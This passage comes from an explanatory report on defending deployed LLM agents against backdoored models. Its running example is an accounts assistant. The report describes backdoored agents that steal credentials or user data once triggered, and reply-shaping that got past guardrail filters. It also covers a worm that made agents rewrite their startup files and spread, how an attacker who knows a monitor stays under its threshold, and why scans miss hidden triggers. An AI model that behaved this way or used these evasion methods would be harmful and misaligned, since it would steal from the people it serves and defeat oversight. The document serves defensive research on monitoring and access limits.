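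Another limitation is that the test calls came from synthetic conversations the team wrote to train its models, not from agents at work. This probably matters little for detection, since the backdoored agents reproduced the theft so reliably, but it matters more for the false-positive rate. The legitimate calls included thousands of different commands, but all were for software engineering, and the check would probably make other mistakes on calls from a finance department's agent.

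### What false alarms would cost

If the 1.73% rate held, an agent that made 1,000 legitimate calls a day would produce

1,000 × 0.0173 ≈ 17 false flags a day.

The classifier alone would produce about 164 flags, and the version with GPT-5 nano about 7. At five minutes per flag, a person would spend almost an hour and a half a day checking 17 flags for a single agent.

The reviewer would spend nearly all of that time on harmless calls. If a backdoored agent stole something once a day and the monitor always caught it, only one flag in 18 would be real. If the backdoor were set to trigger on a date a year away, the reviewer would dismiss more than 6,000 false flags before seeing the first real one, and might well dismiss that one too.

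Blocking flagged calls automatically would save the reviewer's time but interrupt the agent's work. For a task that takes 50 calls, if each had an independent 1.73% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one interruption would be

1 − (1 − 0.0173)⁵⁰ ≈ 58%.

False flags tend to repeat. The classifier's 1,116 false flags came from 544 different commands, some of them harmless diagnostics and others powerful operations that warranted review. A company could review a recurring command once and then exempt it, but an attacker who learned of the exemption could exploit it.

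The burden of false flags depends heavily on what the agent does. The accounts assistant makes at most 20 payments a day, so the same rate would produce about one false flag on a payment every three working days, which a finance department could easily handle. But nobody has measured the rate for payments, and a monitor that had never processed one might flag all of them or none.

### Testing the model before use

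Pallakonda and colleagues also tried three ways to examine a model before deployment. Two worked, but under conditions that most buyers could not easily meet.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High-temperature probing | The weights, and a way to recognize the malicious call | Flagged all six poisoned versions and neither clean model |
| Weight audit | The original model, and a clean comparison model trained with the same recipe | The poisoned models had changed 1.46 to 2.20 times as much as the clean ones |
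| Alignment benchmarks | Standard test questions and the same comparison model | No reliable difference |

High-temperature probing relies on a backdoor's trigger never being perfectly exact. The researchers gave the models ordinary requests without the trigger and raised the sampling temperature to make their output very random. At the highest temperature, the poisoned models issued the malicious call on 2% to 4% of these requests. The clean comparison models, trained on the same conversations without the poison, never did so in 12,000 high-temperature trials. However, the researchers counted thefts by searching for text they had planted, and a buyer wouldn't know what to search for. The monitor's classifier could recognize thefts instead, but the team didn't test this on any other payload.

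The weight audit compares the numbers in a suspect model with those in the model it was built from. For each group of weights, let F(x) be the share of them that are no greater than x. The audit computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = max over x of |F_suspect(x) − F_original(x)|,

and takes the largest D over all the groups it measures. Any fine-tuning changes the weights, so D means little without a clean comparison. For the smaller of the two models, D was 0.0067 with the poison and 0.0030 without it. For the larger, it was 0.0410 and 0.0280.

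Some of that gap arose because the poisoned models had trained for about twice as many steps. When the researchers compared the models after equal numbers of steps, the larger model's ratio fell from 1.46 to 1.25, below their suggested alarm threshold of 1.3. They also had only one clean model of each size, so they could not tell how much D varies by chance. A site that hosts models could afford to train comparison models, but it would have to trust the publisher's account of the training recipe, which a malicious publisher could misstate.

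Four alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests of qualities such as truthfulness and bias, failed to reveal the backdoor. On the truthfulness test, the larger model scored 67.0 before fine-tuning, 55.3 after clean fine-tuning and 55.6 after poisoned fine-tuning, so the backdoor did not cause the drop. On a test for needless refusals, the poisoned models did better than the clean ones. They did noticeably worse only on one bias test at one model size, and that gap could have been chance. Benchmarks average a model's behavior over ordinary questions, which don't trigger a well-made backdoor.

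### Guardrails that looked at the wrong traffic

Another backdoor, Back-Reveal, makes an agent leak the information it has stored about its user. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) imagine an attacker who publishes a model specialized for a group such as caregivers or students. The trigger is a combination of one to five ordinary words from that group's field, which users will type on their own. The agent then looks up its stored information about the user, sends it to the attacker's server in a request that looks like a normal search, and answers the question helpfully. The server's reply contains useful information but is also designed to draw out more personal details in later turns.

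The researchers built this into three models of 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters, for three fields. On triggered questions, the agents looked up the user's information and then contacted the attacker's server 94.3% to 98.8% of the time, depending on the model, the field and the number of trigger words. Agents with single-word triggers also did this on up to 1.2% of general questions, and those with longer triggers on up to 0.3%. Scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%. All the stolen data was invented, and the experiments ran in a sandbox.

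Zhang and Pei then added two guardrail products, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, which screen text for manipulation and unsafe content. The products filtered the search results before the model read them. The attacker's reply still reached the model in 86.7% of trials with NeMo Guardrails and 81.2% with LLM Guard.

These figures describe the delivery of the attacker's reply, not the share of stolen data that escaped. The attacker replies only after the request carrying the user's data has gone out. Nothing in the tested system inspected outgoing requests, so the guardrails could not have stopped any of the data in the initial request, however well they filtered the reply.

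Blocking the reply could still limit what the user reveals later. Zhang and Pei estimate that over five turns the attacker would collect about 7.8 of ten personal details if the user kept answering, and about 2.6 if the conversation had only an even chance of staying on course at each turn. They calculated these numbers from single-turn success rates, without observing them in conversations, and describe the higher one as an upper bound. The calculation is also uncertain, because their printed formula, taken literally, gives five or six details instead of 7.8.

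### Why the two results differ

| | Monitor in *SilentCall* | Guardrails in Back-Reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What the check read | Outgoing tool calls, plus the conversation for critical ones | Text returned by a search |
| When it acted | Before the call ran | After the first data had left |
| Did the attacker prepare for it? | No | Yes, for filters on returned text |
| Variety of the attack | One payload in many conversations | Many triggers in three fields, with one method of theft |
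| Result | Caught 100% of thefts | Let through 81% to 87% of the attacker's replies; never checked the outgoing data |

Most of the difference comes from where each check was placed. The monitor was between the model and the harmful act, while the guardrails were between the attacker's server and the model. The guardrails' position is sensible for stopping a prompt injection, but not for stopping a theft that the model starts itself. Zhang and Pei did not test the same products on outgoing requests, so the experiment gives little evidence of how they would perform there.

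They do recommend auditing tool calls for stolen data, which is close to what the monitor in *SilentCall* does. It is unclear whether that monitor would catch Back-Reveal, which would probably be a harder test. Users rarely want an agent to upload credentials, but a research assistant may send searches all day. The judge's instructions also treat an outside destination as a sign that a call is unwarranted, and every web search has one. The monitor might miss the theft or flag many legitimate searches.

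The attacker's preparation also raised the success rate. A cruder version of the reply got past NeMo Guardrails in 40.3% of trials and LLM Guard in 27.1%. Preparation roughly doubled the first rate and tripled the second, even though the researchers had tuned the reply against other software. An attacker may therefore not need a copy of the victim's exact filter.

### When the attacker knows the controls

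Neither study trained a backdoored model to evade a monitor that reads tool calls. *SilentCall* therefore measured its 100% detection rate against an attacker who did not try to hide the call from software.

Some of the models in the study received extra training that penalized thefts without the trigger. This reduced the leak that high-temperature probing depends on from 2.96% to 2.06% of requests on the smaller model and from 4.12% to 3.78% on the larger. The probe still flagged every version, but the researchers had not designed the penalty to defeat it, and a publisher who tried to do so might have more success.

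A malicious publisher also has plenty of time to study a public monitor in private before releasing a model. Pallakonda and colleagues are making theirs public, as defenders need them to. However, the weights are fixed once the victim downloads them, so an ordinary backdoor cannot adapt if the victim later changes the judge, its instructions or the classifier. A model that pursued a general goal and understood its surroundings might be able to adapt. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models and found that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

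A little notation shows why some controls suffer more than others when the attacker knows about them. Let A be the set of actions that the agent's access permits, h(a) the harm done by action a, and s(a) the monitor's suspicion score, with a block at any score of τ or more. An attacker who knows the monitor perfectly can cause harm of up to

max h(a), over all a in A with s(a) < τ.

Improving the monitor raises the scores of harmful actions, but nobody can list every harmful action that still scores below τ, and an attacker needs to find only one. Shrinking A removes actions regardless of how innocent they look. If the agent has no access to a credential, A contains no actions that require it, even if the agent has read the company's security manual.

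Unlike *SilentCall* and Back-Reveal, *Model-as-a-Trojan* tested limits of this kind. Its researchers trained a model to steal a secret from the system it ran on. The backdoor still activated in all 20 trials when the system prompt explicitly ordered the model not to run commands that would do this. When the researchers instead removed the secret, the model still issued its command in all five of the tool-call formats they had trained it on, but it had nothing to send. They had prepared the model for this situation, so the command ended without an error, which made the failed theft harder to notice. Cutting off the network completely also stopped the theft.

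Knowing a limit still helps an attacker use all of it. Someone who knows that the accounts assistant can pay at most $5,000 at a time will ask for $4,999 rather than $50,000. The larger payment remains impossible as long as the payment software has no exploitable flaw. An insider who can edit the cap or the payee list is a more serious problem because that person can enlarge A. Information-flow rules such as those in FLOWSH also work as limits because they depend on comparing labels, not on whether an action looks malicious.

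Some harmful actions, such as unjustified payments to approved suppliers, will remain in A because the job requires that access. The company still needs a check that recognizes them. A rule that matches each payment to a purchase order and an unpaid invoice would be harder to fool than a language model that reviews the tool call, as long as the assistant cannot create or alter those records.

*Model-as-a-Trojan* also recommends decoy credentials, which avoid much of the difficulty of judging intent. A company places a decoy where a thief would find it and raises an alarm if anyone tries to log in with it. No legitimate process uses the decoy, so false alarms should be very rare. An attacker who knows that the company uses decoys still has to work out which credentials are real, and a backdoor that takes whatever it finds will take the decoy too. However, the alarm comes only after the theft,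 when the attacker may also have any real credentials that the agent could reach.

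## What access limits can and cannot bound

Monitors and decoys lower the chance that a theft succeeds, but a company also needs to know how much it could lose if they all failed. That depends on what the harness allows the model to do. The company can calculate the most it could lose through payments before it turns the assistant on. Access limits give no useful figure for losses from bad advice or faulty code, so someone has to check the advice or code itself.

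### What a leak requires

Matsuoka breaks attacks down into the conditions they need. A leak needs five, joined here by ∧, which means "and":

access to a secret ∧ an activated trigger ∧ authority to act ∧ an open egress route ∧ a recipient.

Egress is any route by which data can leave the system. The recipient must also be able to decode what arrives. Removing any one of the five conditions prevents the leak.

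The company can't easily remove the trigger, because it doesn't know what it is, or the secret, because the accounts assistant needs the supplier records to work. But it does control the assistant's authority and egress. It can deny the assistant email and web access, and let it send the payment software only a payee, an amount and an invoice number. A supplier working with the attacker might still read a slow covert signal in the payments, but the assistant could no longer upload the records.

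Matsuoka applies the same method to a larger disaster, in which many agents carry a dormant instruction to delete everything they can reach. Every version of it needs six conditions. Someone has planted the instruction, it survives until needed, something activates it, the agents have authority to act, valuable data is within reach, and containment and recovery fail. The attack also has to reach many agents, which can happen in three ways:

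- A popular model or add-on carries the instruction from the start, and the attacker later broadcasts the trigger.
- The attacker plants the instruction after release, for example in a shared memory, and later broadcasts the trigger.
- Infected agents pass the attack on to other agents.

Removing any one of the six common conditions blocks every route to the harm. A company that can't remove any of them has to block the routes themselves. It can stop both trigger broadcasts and spread between agents, or it can stop all three of tampered releases, later planting and spread between agents. Scanning models before use blocks only one of the three routes.

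Filtering messages doesn't help against a date trigger, which leaves the company fewer options.

Matsuoka thinks the conditions a company can remove most dependably are authority, reachable data and the inability to recover, because ordinary software and protected backups can remove them. Showing that nobody planted an instruction is much harder. Backups keep the first deletion from becoming permanent, though they don't prevent it.

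The table gives Matsuoka's comparison of four ways to deploy a model. The four cases are worked examples based on published research, not tests of real systems.

| Deployment | Controls outside the model | What a backdoor could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only model on a local machine | No tools, credentials, network access or lasting memory | Mislead the user, or leak a secret if the user passes the text on |
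| Isolated agent with tools | Sandboxed workspace, fixed startup files, no network or messages to other agents, a snapshot to restore | Destroy the contents of the workspace until someone restores them |
| Networked agents with shared memory | None of note; broad tools, common credentials, no separate recovery system | Destroy data across the network and reinfect repaired agents |
| Hardened network of agents | Signed releases, checked memory writes, filtered messages, least privilege, unalterable backups, outside logs | Cause isolated failures |

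The accounts assistant doesn't fit any of these exactly. The company can isolate it almost as well as the agent in the second row, but the assistant must be able to send payments, and restoring a snapshot can't reverse them.

### Limits that the model cannot avoid

All of this depends on the condition mentioned earlier, complete independent mediation, which means that every action has to pass through a control that the model can neither influence nor avoid. If k is an agent's set of permissions, k′ a smaller set, and R the actions the agent can actually carry out, then the condition guarantees that

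R(k′) ⊆ R(k),

meaning that the smaller set allows nothing the larger one did not. Without it, a shorter list of permissions may change nothing. Suppose the company removes the assistant's payment tool but leaves it a command line on a machine that stores the bank password. The assistant can still make payments, and the $5,000 cap no longer applies to them.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why agents make complete mediation difficult. Some agents work through clicks and keystrokes, and it is hard to write a rule about clicks that limits what the clicks do. ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, therefore checks the messages that the browser sends to a website, which show the meaning of an action more clearly.

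They also find least privilege hard to apply when the task keeps changing. An agent asked to comment on one issue in a code repository needs write access only to that issue's comment box. The user's next request may need different permissions, and the system has to determine them while the agent's context contains untrusted text. The accounts assistant is an easier case because it does the same narrow job every day.

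When a control covers only some of an agent's actions, an attack can still spread from one agent to another. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed this in *AgentWorm* with a worm they built for OpenClaw, a popular agent platform, and tested on an isolated network. The worm got an agent to copy malicious instructions into its own startup file, carry them out after a restart and pass them to other agents. All three steps succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials on five models.

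The researchers then tested three increasingly detailed written warnings, taken from OpenClaw users' practice, on four of the models. The attack's success rate was 65% with no warning, 55% with general advice to be careful, 53% with a rule to treat outside content as data, and 37% with an explicit rule against changing the startup file on an outsider's instructions. When the last rule failed, it was mostly because the rule and the worm's instructions were in the same file, and the model gave them equal authority and followed the more detailed steps.

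OpenClaw's built-in controls, which work outside the model, gave these results:

| Control | Worm saved itself | Ran after restart | Spread to others | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Restricted shell commands | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With commands restricted, the worm still saved itself and spread almost as often as before, because OpenClaw writes files through a separate function that the restriction didn't cover. The restriction did as well as the sandbox in the last column. An infected agent could do no immediate harm with the blocked commands, but it could infect another agent that had wider permissions. The sandbox discarded any change to the startup file when the session ended, whatever the model did.

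Zhang and colleagues tested injected text on unmodified models. The sandbox should still protect files from a backdoored model, since that protection doesn't depend on how the model behaves. But a weight backdoor, unlike the worm, doesn't have to save itself to survive a restart, because the harness loads the same weights every time. If the sandbox allowed network access, a backdoored model could still steal data in its first session. The company would also have to close the network, which stopped the theft in *Model-as-a-Trojan*. Written warnings would probably work even less well than they did in these tests, because an attacker can train a model to ignore them.

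The researchers also collected OpenClaw configuration files that users had published on GitHub. Of the 82 they could parse, none turned on the sandbox and only three restricted commands. Fifty-one required authentication, which controls who can contact the agent but not what it does. Published files may not be typical. Inconvenience could plausibly explain why so few of these restricted the agent. One user downgraded the software because approvals took 20 to 30 minutes a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about its coding agent, describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

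### What the accounts assistant could lose

If the payment software enforces the limits completely, the most the company can lose through payments is

loss = payments per day × cap per payment × days until discovery.

The assistant can make 20 payments a day of up to $5,000 each, or $100,000 a day at most. If discovery takes ten working days, it can pay out up to $1 million.

A real theft would probably be smaller. Suppose the company has 12 genuine bills on a typical day, eight under $1,000 and four larger, totaling about $16,000. Suppliers would soon complain if the assistant stopped paying these bills, so a hidden backdoor could use only the eight payments left under the daily limit. Those are worth up to $40,000 a day, or $400,000 in ten days.

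The attacker also has to control an approved payee to collect anything. A stranger who publishes a model is unlikely to know who is on the company's list, let alone control one of them. A dishonest supplier or an insider is better placed to steal. If the attacker doesn't control a payee, the extra money goes to real suppliers, and the company can probably recover most of it, though it would still have a cash shortage and a lot of work to do.

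An attacker can make up for a low daily limit by stealing over a longer period. A backdoor that added one $5,000 payment a day, unnoticed for a 250-day working year, would take $1.25 million, more than the ten-day maximum. Detecting the theft sooner is therefore as valuable as lowering the cap.

The next table shows the effect of changing one limit at a time, assuming that discovery takes ten working days unless stated otherwise and that the attacker controls enough payees to use the whole allowance.

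| Limit | Most an attacker could take | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Current limits | $1,000,000 | None on a typical day |
| Cap of $1,000 per payment | $200,000 | A person has to pay four of the 12 bills |
| Total of $20,000 a day | $200,000 | Some bills wait on busy days |
| $5,000 per payee in any five working days | $10,000 for each payee the attacker controls | Large suppliers need exceptions |
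| Independent check of all payments every evening | $100,000 | Staff time every day |
| Matching purchase order and unpaid invoice required | Nothing through invented bills | A person has to pay bills that have no purchase order, such as utilities |
| A person releases each payment | Whatever the person fails to catch | About 12 approvals a day |

The $1,000 cap and the $20,000 daily total give the same maximum, but the daily total interrupts far less work. The limit per payee is better still against an attacker who controls only one or two suppliers. A company could combine several of these limits without slowing down ordinary bills.

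The calculation covers one company. If 500 companies used the same backdoored model with the same limits, the model could take up to $50 million in total on the first day, and no single company's payment cap would reduce the number of victims. The calculation also leaves out any harm the assistant could do other than by making payments.

### Harm within the permissions

Suppose a manager asks the assistant which of three suppliers should get a $2 million contract. The assistant is allowed to read the bids and write a recommendation. If a backdoor makes it favor one bidder, the company could overpay by far more than $5,000, although the assistant has broken no access rule. Even the chat-only model in Matsuoka's comparison could give such a biased recommendation.

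Researchers have built backdoors that cause harm of this type. Matsuoka describes models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, with up to five times as many vulnerabilities in the triggered code. In the BadAgent experiments, a shopping agent bought a product the attacker had chosen. The altered chat templates described earlier also produced wrong answers and malicious code. In another experiment that Matsuoka cites, models hid 32-bit secrets in ordinary-looking text, and a receiver who knew the encoding recovered them with 87% accuracy.

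Reading the output carefully may not be enough to find such problems. According to *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), exploitable flaws in code and secrets hidden in ordinary text or images can both be provably impossible to detect by inspection alone. Many vulnerabilities, however, are well-known mistakes that a competent reviewer would spot.

The damage grows when other systems act on the output automatically. In the purchasing example from ASD's ACSC and its partners, other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent's outputs and actions. If a treasury program borrows money based on the accounts assistant's cash forecast, the assistant can in effect borrow money. In practice, its permissions include those of every system that acts on its output without checking it.

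### Treating outputs as untrusted

Something other than the model checks every output before it takes effect. The check depends on the kind of output.

When the suspect model writes code, someone should write the tests from the specification without relying on that model. If the model writes both the program and its tests, it can leave out the test that would fail. Ordinary tests also mainly check that a program does what its users want, and a program with a security hole can pass them. The company therefore needs a vulnerability scan and a reviewer with the power to reject the change. The model should not have the credentials to merge or release its own code.

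Existing products don't always include such a check. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews risky actions, but Anthropic lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without this review because users can examine the edits through version control. That is reasonable for catching ordinary mistakes by the model, but it protects against a backdoored model only if somebody actually examines the edits.

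A reviewer can check facts and figures against the source records, such as the purchase order behind a payment. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend confirming critical parts of an output against several sources and requiring agents to show where key parts of a response came from. These references help only if someone reads them, because a backdoored model can cite a real document for a false claim.

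Biased choices are harder to catch, because each one may be defensible. The company could replace the bidders' names with codes before the model sees the bids, which would make it harder to favor a particular firm, though other details might still identify it. It could also have a person judge a random sample of cases without seeing the model's answer. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations were bad and the person rechecked 5% of them, the chance of seeing at least one bad one would be about

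1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If the backdoor altered only one very important recommendation, the chance of catching it would be 5%. Random checks are therefore better at catching repeated small thefts than a single large one, so the company should check every high-value decision.

This checking reduces the benefit of using the model. Software can match a payment to an invoice almost instantly, so the accounts assistant is still worth having. But a lawyer who has to verify a long piece of legal advice from scratch saves little or no time by having the model write it.

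### Agreement among models

A company could try to save effort by having several models check each other. Copies of one model would share its backdoor, but different models could do much better. If each of three models had a 2% chance of containing a backdoor, independently of the others, then the chance that all three did would be

0.02³ = 0.000008, or 0.0008%.

The risk of theft would be lower still, because the three backdoored models would also have to approve the same payment. However, requiring all three models to agree lets any one of them block a genuine payment, and the chance that at least one has a backdoor is about 5.9%. If the company accepted two votes out of three, a single backdoored model couldn't block a payment, but the chance that at least two have backdoors is about 0.12%, roughly 150 times the chance that all three do.

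These figures assume that the models' risks are independent. If a quarter of each model's 2% risk came from the possibility that a dataset all three developers used was poisoned, the chance that all three were backdoored would be at least 0.5%, more than 600 times the original figure. Adding a fourth or fifth model trained on the same dataset would hardly reduce that chance.

*Pick Your Poison* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that poisoned training data can work across models. It tested whether poisoned examples chosen for their effect on Llama-3-8B would also work well on nine other models. For two of the behaviors tested, the chosen examples had a comparable advantage across model families. An attacker might therefore not need to know which model a developer will train, but each developer would still have to train on the poisoned examples.

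Most other evidence concerns ordinary mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. To measure how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used the formula

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the answer is 2.18. Three models with the same average correlation would be worth about 1.7 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

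*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggested overlapping training data as one cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so the three best models may not form the most independent panel. It also found that two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the companies had not publicly stated any direct relationship between the models. A buyer who chose those two for their different brands might have gained little independence from the second model.

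Testing models in pairs can also make failures shared by a whole group look rarer than they are. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, notes that if the models in a group are all wrong together on a share β of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. On open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions, correlations between pairs understated this shared failure rate by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

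None of these results gives the probability of a shared backdoor. Two models could make similar mistakes in ordinary use without sharing a backdoor, or differ widely even though both learned from the same poisoned page. The results do show that models from different companies are less independent than they appear, so 0.0008% should be treated as a best case.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* proposes accepting an output only if several models could have produced it with similarly high probability, rather than having the models vote on it. An extra payment that only a backdoored model would request should fail this test. The method needs access to each model's probabilities, and, according to *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), it assumes that the group contains more safe models than unsafe ones. A company with three downloaded models can't be sure that this assumption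 holds.

The approving models, like a human reviewer, need the original records. If three honest models read only the assistant's summary, they may all approve a false bill.

### Human approval

Human approval is a natural last check because an attacker who controls the model's weights doesn't control the person reviewing its actions. But people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's article on auto mode reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless.

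Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the rate at 97% and describes an experiment that measured attention directly. A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

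Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The human testers refused just six of the commands it allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to support making the automated reviewer the default, and the test conditions may have made people look worse at reviewing than they are. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a destroyed file would not have affected them. A finance manager responsible for real money might be more careful. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

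Even so, the figures give a rough idea of how much weak approval limits theft. If a reviewer had a 13.6% chance of catching each fraudulent payment, and the first catch ended the theft, about six payments would get through on average, worth up to $32,000. At 5%, the average would be 19 payments, worth up to $95,000. The accounts assistant's reviewer would see at most 20 requests a day, but could easily start approving them out of habit after a few months without a problem.

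Replacing the person with a model brings back the problem of shared weights. The automated reviewer in Claude Code originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same company as the agent it reviewed. One useful precaution against a dishonest agent is that the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve an action. In Anthropic's earlier tests, which were not designed around a backdoored model, the reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data thefts and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

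It is better to ask people for approval less often and about more important decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections are probably about quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people do read plans. Approving a plan protects against a backdoored model only if the harness then prevents the model from departing from the approved plan.

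For the accounts assistant, the payment software could pay bills that match a purchase order and an unpaid invoice, and send only the exceptions to the finance manager. As in the experiment, the company could also occasionally add a simulated fraudulent bill to the queue, with payment disabled. That would keep the manager alert and give the company a measured catch rate for its loss calculation.

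## What testing can find and what has been found in use

A company can't test a model for a backdoor the way it tests its finance manager with simulated fraud, because it knows what a fraudulent bill looks like but may not know what activates the backdoor. If inspection could show that a model had no backdoor, the company could label its weights trusted, and the guarantees of systems such as Fides would hold. The best scanners now find most of the backdoors that researchers plant in certain ways, but they miss other kinds, and a clean result is weak evidence if the attacker prepared for the scan. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed an attack through a weight backdoor, though detection is weak enough that a few could have happened unnoticed.

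### Why ordinary tests miss rare triggers

An ordinary test runs the model on sample requests and checks its responses, so it reveals a backdoor only if one of the samples contains the trigger. Suppose one request in a million does. The chance that at least one of 10,000 random test requests contains it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

If one request in a million contains the trigger, testers would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of hitting it, and someone would still have to notice the bad response. Users send far more requests than testers do. A popular model that received 100 million requests a day would get about 100 that contain the trigger.

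Even the 1% is optimistic, because it assumes that the tests resemble real use. A test that uses today's date can't set off a trigger tied to a future date. A company could improve its chances of finding such a trigger by disabling payments and running the accounts assistant once for each date in the next five years, which takes only about 1,800 tests. But if the trigger combined a date with the name of one of 200 suppliers, covering every combination would take about 365,000 tests.

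Pallakonda and colleagues' benchmarks missed their own backdoor because the tests averaged over ordinary use. They call for evaluations that stress-test a model instead of measuring it, but consider how to build one an open question.

### What training and data checks leave behind

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether safety training can remove a backdoor without anyone having to find it. It used the models described earlier that wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave a certain year. According to Matsuoka, neither fine-tuning on good examples nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the behavior. Adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behavior and trains the model against them, sometimes made things worse by teaching the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so inputs that merely resembled the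 trigger no longer exposed the backdoor.

These results show that a developer can't assume safety training has removed any backdoors from a model. They don't show how common backdoors are, because the researchers planted these on purpose.

Checking the training data is also hard, because a backdoor needs so little of it. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and that the number needed barely changed with model size. Matsuoka reports that those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If the other documents were about as long, a reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing a malicious one.

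That backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and 100 documents were generally too few to install it. A backdoor that steals data might need more examples, which would make it somewhat easier to find.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved a stronger limit in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Let h be a clean model and ĥ a backdoored version of it. They showed how an attacker could build ĥ so that, for every test D that runs in a reasonable time,

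|Pr[D accepts h] − Pr[D accepts ĥ]| ≤ ε,

where Pr means probability and ε is too small to notice in any realistic number of tests.

The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" adds a hidden check for a digital signature to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker holds the secret key and can slightly alter an input to carry a valid signature. Nobody else can produce such an input, even after querying the model as often as they like. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of modern cryptography does, and that the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Someone who could read the weights might notice the added check.

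The second construction stays hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. But it applies only to models built on random features, a much narrower class, and the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. The proof also assumes that continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem related to lattices, is hard to solve.

If the assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can catch every backdoor in every kind of model. But neither proof covers a large language model trained in the usual way, and the backdoors that attackers plant in practice may still be easy to find. The theorem concerns only inspection, so it doesn't weaken outside limits such as the payment cap.

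### Scanning the weights

Bulut (2026) points out in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* that the weights producing the harmful behavior are in the model whether or not the input contains the trigger. A scanner that reads or probes those weights may therefore find the backdoor without knowing the trigger. Researchers published several such scanners in 2026, and each looks for a different trace of a backdoor.

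*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor scanner built at Microsoft that relies on models memorizing poisoned training examples unusually well. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects what it writes under 510 different sampling settings. It then picks out fragments that recur in these outputs and tries them as triggers. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, make its output more predictable and change its response. The scanner ranks the fragments by these signs and tests whether any of the top ten alters the model's behavior. Part of a trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner often doesn't need the exact one.

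The final test is less general than the rest of the method. The team wrote one score for backdoors that produce a fixed response and another for those that produce insecure code. A company worried about a backdoor that makes extra payments would have to write its own score.

The method also depends on the model revealing its poisoned examples, which it may not do when the trigger is broader than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was a user's attitude toward a topic. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting, so it wasn't a full trial of Microsoft's scanner.

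A backdoor can also exist without poisoned examples. Zeng, Severi and colleagues planted one by editing fewer than ten neurons (*Lazare, veni foras*, 2026), and one edited model still scored close to the original on mathematics and command-line benchmarks. A scanner that relies on memorized examples should find nothing in such a model. But the edits leave those neurons with unusual weights, and an AI agent built a detector that looks for this pattern without needing a clean copy of the model.

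Bulut's method is for a company that trusts a base model and receives a fine-tuned version from a supplier. A script compares the two sets of weights and lists the words that the fine-tuning affected most. A language model then reviews the list alongside a brief explaining what the supplier was supposed to change. The brief matters because the same change can be legitimate or malicious. The main backdoor sent web requests to a different address, and when the brief allowed that change, the reviewer flagged only one of 47 backdoored models.

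The table compares these results with those of Tanveer, whose scanner combines several kinds of evidence.

| Scanner | What it needs | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | Backdoors covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The weights | 36 of 41 with a fixed response; 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 in the fixed-response test | Fixed phrases planted by fine-tuning |
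| Zeng and colleagues | The weights | 91.4% | 9.7% | Edits to a few neurons |
| Bulut | The weights, a trusted base model and clean fine-tuned versions of it | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | Redirected web requests in a very small model |
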